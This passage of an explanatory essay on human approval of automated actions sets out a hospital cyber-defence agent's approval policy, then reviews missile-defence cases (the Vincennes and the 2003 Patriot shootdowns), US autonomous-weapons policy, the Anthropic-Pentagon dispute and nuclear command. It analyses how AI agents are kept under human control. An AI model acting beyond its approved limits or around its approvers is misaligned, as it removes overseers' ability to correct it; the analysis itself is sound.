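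The hardest choice is what to do about the record servers when nobody answers. If the attack is elsewhere on the network, the policy leaves them connected and relies on the smaller blocks to slow the attack. The agent may disconnect them without approval only if two independent sensors show that something is encrypting the records. By then the wards are about to lose the records anyway, so disconnecting the servers does less harm. An attacker could fake this evidence only by getting into the record servers, and then disconnecting them is probably right. Disconnecting a server won't stop a program already running on it, but it will cut off an intruder who is controlling the program from radiology.

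| Action | Who decides | Time limit | Default if nobody answers | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page the analyst | Agent | None | Agent calls the next person after 5 minutes | Monthly count of false alarms |
| Block an outside address | Agent, except for a protected list that includes the laboratory | 4 hours | Block ends | Next working day |
| Isolate a workstation | Agent, for up to three an hour and never a machine in use for treatment | 1 hour | Isolation ends, unless the machine is still rewriting files | Within 24 hours |
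| Disable an account | Agent, but one approver for accounts that responders need | Until the owner proves their identity | Ordinary accounts stay off; responders' accounts stay on | Within 24 hours |
| Block radiology from the record servers | Agent | 30 minutes | Block ends, unless a second sensor still shows an attack | Within 24 hours |
| Disconnect the record servers because of an attack elsewhere | Any two of the three approvers | 1 hour, unless two approvers extend it | Servers stay connected; agent keeps the smaller blocks and calls deputies | Within 24 hours |
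| Disconnect the record servers when two sensors show encryption on them | Agent | 30 minutes to reach two approvers | Servers stay offline; agent calls the duty executive | Same day, with a report to the board |
| Open a read-only copy during a shutdown | Duty clinical manager alone, if a patient is in danger | 15 minutes | Ward uses its offline list of allergies and doses | Next morning, for every use |
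| Reconnect the record servers early | Two approvers, including the analyst or a deputy | None | Servers stay offline until the shutdown's own limit, if it has one | Within 24 hours |
| Change the record system's software | Two approvers, after a test on a copy | 1 hour for any ward manager to veto | No change without approval; change proceeds if nobody vetoes it | After one week |
| Delete a backup | Three of five approvers | 24 hours in which any approver can cancel | No deletion without approval; deletion proceeds if nobody cancels it | Before deletion, by someone who didn't approve it |
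| Act on an outside computer | Nobody at the hospital | None | Hospital reports it to the police | After the police reply |
| Change this policy | Board | 6 months | Agent asks before every step except paging | At each renewal |

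## Missile defence and nuclear weapons

The hospital can leave its record servers connected for a few minutes while two people answer their phones. A warship under missile attack can't wait that long, because a late shot can kill the crew, but a mistaken one can kill everyone aboard an airliner. Armed forces have run automated defences under these conditions for about forty years. Most of these systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, so they resemble a security team's playbooks more than an AI agent, but they raise the same question about approval.

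### Choosing who fires

Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, links a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes several modes that a crew can set for different kinds of target. In most of them, the computer prepares the shot and a person must order it. In Auto-Special mode, the computer fires at anything that meets criteria the captain has approved, unless someone stops it. Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator orders each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only intervene.

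The same equipment can therefore have a person in the loop for aircraft and on the loop for ballistic missiles. This makes sense because aircraft are slower and much more likely to be friendly or civilian.

Ships' close-in guns have the least time to react. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, can search for, track and shoot at a missile without further orders once the crew has switched it to automatic. It is effective to roughly 1.5 kilometres. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second crosses that distance in five seconds, and a supersonic one at 900 metres a second takes less than two. In the five minutes that the hospital's 2-of-3 approval takes on average, the slower missile would travel 90 kilometres.

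In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. Automatic fire can also be dangerous. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

A person could add almost nothing in those last seconds, and few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed and range. For similar reasons, the hospital's policy lets the agent disconnect the record servers without human approval once two sensors detect encryption on them. A person still decides beforehand whether to switch the ship's gun to automatic, and nearby friendly aircraft are a good reason not to.

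### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet in a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending and speeding up.

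The mistake seems to have begun when an operator briefly saw a military identification code and attributed it to the airliner. The operator had probably left the equipment querying the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Crew members then interpreted later information to fit the F-14 they expected, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". Later analysts have suggested that the reports of a descent came instead from a reused track number. The system had given the airliner a new number and assigned the old one to a distant US aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude.

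The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the gun battle. The ship radioed warnings, but the airliner couldn't receive the ones sent on the military frequency, and its pilots may not have realised that the others were meant for them. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but waited until it was about 10 away.

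Human approval was fully in place. Rogers had the authority to refuse and took some time to decide. He had also told his superior, who agreed to the plan on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. In k-of-n terms, two people had approved, but the superior knew only what the Vincennes had reported, so the second approval was a primed check, like most of those in the study of nurses.

The approval failed mainly because the captain relied on his crew's summary instead of the recorded data. The correct altitude was available, but the large displays didn't show it. An operator had to read it from a small screen and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, though that design made this crucial information hard to see. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain of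 a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged that it wasn't a threat, so a human could have reached the opposite decision about the same aircraft.

Aegis had the right altitude for Flight 655 but hadn't identified it as an airliner. Whether the system would have fired in automatic mode depends on the criteria the captain had set. A rule that took account of the aircraft's climb might have prevented the shootdown, but one based on distance and unanswered warnings might have caused it sooner. The case therefore doesn't show that the computer should have decided.

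### Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait wrongly classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The error came from the system, whereas in the Vincennes case people misreported correct data.

The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no answer, probably because the equipment had failed. The battery was still waiting for communications equipment, so it lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many such weapons worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, which made it easier for a friendly jet to match them. The crew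 had trained to recognise general threats but not to spot false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was therefore the better choice that night, but it would have looked much worse if the object had been a missile aimed at their radar.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to the army psychologist John Hawley, who studied Patriot for decades, crews had responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping their launchers on standby. When what looked like a missile appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The people involved had meant to keep control of the shot, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as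 the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. In the same period, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If every sortie had passed one battery and Patriot had misclassified only one in 10,000 as a threat, it would have raised about four false alarms. That is nearly half the number of enemy missiles, despite the low error rate, because real attacks were so rare.

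The board concluded that Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, with largely automatic operation and operators trained to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were already involved, so this would help only if operators also had better information and training. The board also criticised aircraft identification and communication between units, which probably mattered more.

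Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a similar concern about newer systems. They said human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### US policy on autonomous weapons

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's main policy on these systems, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). A Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition.

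The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, points out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The 2023 text kept that approach. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems such weapons raise.

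The directive requires approval of the weapon's design. Three senior officials must agree before formal development starts, and three must agree again before troops receive the weapon. Two of the officials are the same at both stages. This is a 3-of-3 rule for a class of actions, and months or years may pass between the approval and the first shot. The directive also requires each engagement to stay within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If the weapon can't comply, it must stop or request input from its operator. In the terms used for cyber defence, these limits form an autonomy envelope with an escalation threshold.

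Defences against attacks too fast for people get an exemption from the senior review. To qualify, a weapon has to:

- have an operator supervising it;
- aim at objects and not people;
- provide local defence against attacks that are "time-critical" or that come in numbers too large to handle one by one;
- protect an installation, ship, aircraft or vehicle with people in it.

Such a weapon still goes through ordinary testing and approval, and the laws of war still apply. The exemption reflects the sensible idea that a supervised gun protecting its own ship poses limited risk. It does less to protect an airliner, because this wording treats an aircraft as an object even when it is full of passengers. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The argument about lost time is weaker for these weapons, because the defender may lose only equipment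 if a shot comes late.

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply if a military hospital used an agent to disconnect its own record servers.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the best guide to current policy.

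The memorandum suggests a direction for the update, which has to respect the chain of command and fit a policy that includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That describes a human on the loop, and a person who can correct a Patriot battery only after it fires is too late to save the aircraft. Senator Ruben Gallego has sent the Pentagon a letter asking how it will protect troops and civilians under a rapid revision. His office says he also warns in the letter against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

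Some members of Congress want firmer limits. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say on any action by an autonomous weapon, according to Gizmodo. Read strictly, that could rule out using the Phalanx gun in automatic mode, unless switching it on, or being able to switch it off, counts as the final say. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban "most fully autonomous weapons", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, which leaves room for exceptions. The annual defence bill may also set rules, but in July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the path to final passage uncertain.

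### Anthropic, the Pentagon and missile defence

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. According to Townhall's *The Curse of Being a Historian* (2026), Anthropic refused because it considered the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also objected to mass surveillance.

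The Washington Post reported in February that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

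Michael said in March that a human operator, with perhaps 90 seconds to respond to a hypersonic missile, may be unable to do the job that an automated system could. He also objected to negotiating exceptions one at a time, since the Pentagon can't predict every future need. In a public statement in February, Amodei said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems aren't reliable enough to run them. He offered joint research to make those systems more reliable.

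If Anthropic's account is right, the two sides agreed about missile defence and disagreed about who sets the limits. The Pentagon reasonably argues that a defence with 90 seconds to act can't depend on a phone call to a supplier. That supports settling permissions in advance, but it doesn't show that they should be unlimited. The June memorandum favoured the Pentagon's position on control by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on.

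The speed argument also does little to settle whether a language model belongs in the system, since Aegis and Patriot were shooting down missiles long before Claude existed. Their record suggests that telling an attacker from a friend is the harder problem, and Amodei's doubts about reliability apply directly to it.

### Why nuclear retaliation is different

Interception and nuclear retaliation both respond to an incoming missile and may start with the same radar warning, but only interception can stop the missile and save the people it is about to hit. The table compares the two responses.

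| | Close-in gun | Longer-range interceptor | Nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to launch before warheads land; much longer if forces survive |
| If the threat isn't real | Rounds may hit a nearby ship or aircraft | The target may be an airliner or a friendly jet | A nuclear war may begin |
| If the response is late | The missile hits the ship | The missile hits the base or city | The enemy may destroy some weapons, but survivors can still be used |

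A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. After officers have assessed the warning and reached the president, he or she could have under ten minutes to decide. This deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the warheads arrive. Submarines at sea would probably survive the attack and could retaliate hours or days later.

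Retaliation is about the clearest case for waiting under the earlier rule, because a mistake would do enormous harm, while each extra minute adds little to the damage as long as enough weapons survive. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued the opposite in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They feared that faster weapons would leave a president no time to respond, and that an enemy might therefore hope to win by striking first. They proposed an automated system that would retaliate according to decisions made beforehand. Their worry about time is fair, but protecting submarines and communications addresses it without letting a false alarm start a war.

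In US nuclear forces, the two-person rule applies to the crews who handle the weapons and carry out a launch order. It does not cover the decision to launch, which the president alone can make.

### What the Petrov case proves

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

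Petrov had no confirmation when he made that report, and he put the odds of a real attack at about even. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new system. Ground radar also showed nothing, though missiles would have taken several minutes to come into its view.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to assess the warning and pass it up. If he had reported an attack, senior officers and political leaders would still have had to believe it and order a launch, and they might have waited for the radar too. Nobody can know how likely they were to get it wrong, so the common claim that Petrov saved the world can't be confirmed. Because the Soviet Union kept the incident secret for years, much of the story rests on later recollections.

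The case shows that a person can reject a machine's high-confidence warning by using knowledge the machine lacks, here about how a nuclear war would probably start. It can't show how often people do so, because it involves only one officer on one night, and a colleague on the same shift might have reported an attack. The same instinct would not always be safe, because an officer who distrusts new equipment could also dismiss a real warning.

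American false alarms suggest that a second, independent source of evidence is a more dependable safeguard than intuition like Petrov's. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on US warning displays as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which the fault hadn't affected. They found no sign of missiles and called off the alert within minutes. The captain of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew in Kuwait had no such second source.

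### What the United States and China have agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's written account of the meeting included this affirmation, and China's official summary made a similar point. These are public statements, not a treaty, and they include no definition of human control and no way to check compliance.

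The next commitment was broader but less firmly recorded. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that China's account did say the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

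| Date | Commitment | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| November 2026 | AI always under human control | China's written account |
| November 2026 | Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks only |

Bessent's version would matter most for missile defence, and it is the hardest to interpret. If "involved" means approving each shot, neither country could let a close-in gun fire automatically at targets picked by AI. If it means only that a person switched the gun on, the promise changes very little. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that countries have not agreed even on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so each government can interpret "involved" as it prefers.

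The United States has also put part of the nuclear commitment into domestic law. The defence act for 2025 states a policy that AI shouldn't compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in March 2026 would go further and prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, according to the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office.

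These nuclear commitments concern the decision or the launch, and don't clearly cover the warning that comes first. A president could keep full control of the decision and still order a launch because an AI system had reported missiles that didn't exist. Preventing that would take another rule, for example that an AI system's warning doesn't count as confirmed until people reading data directly from a separate sensor see the same attack.
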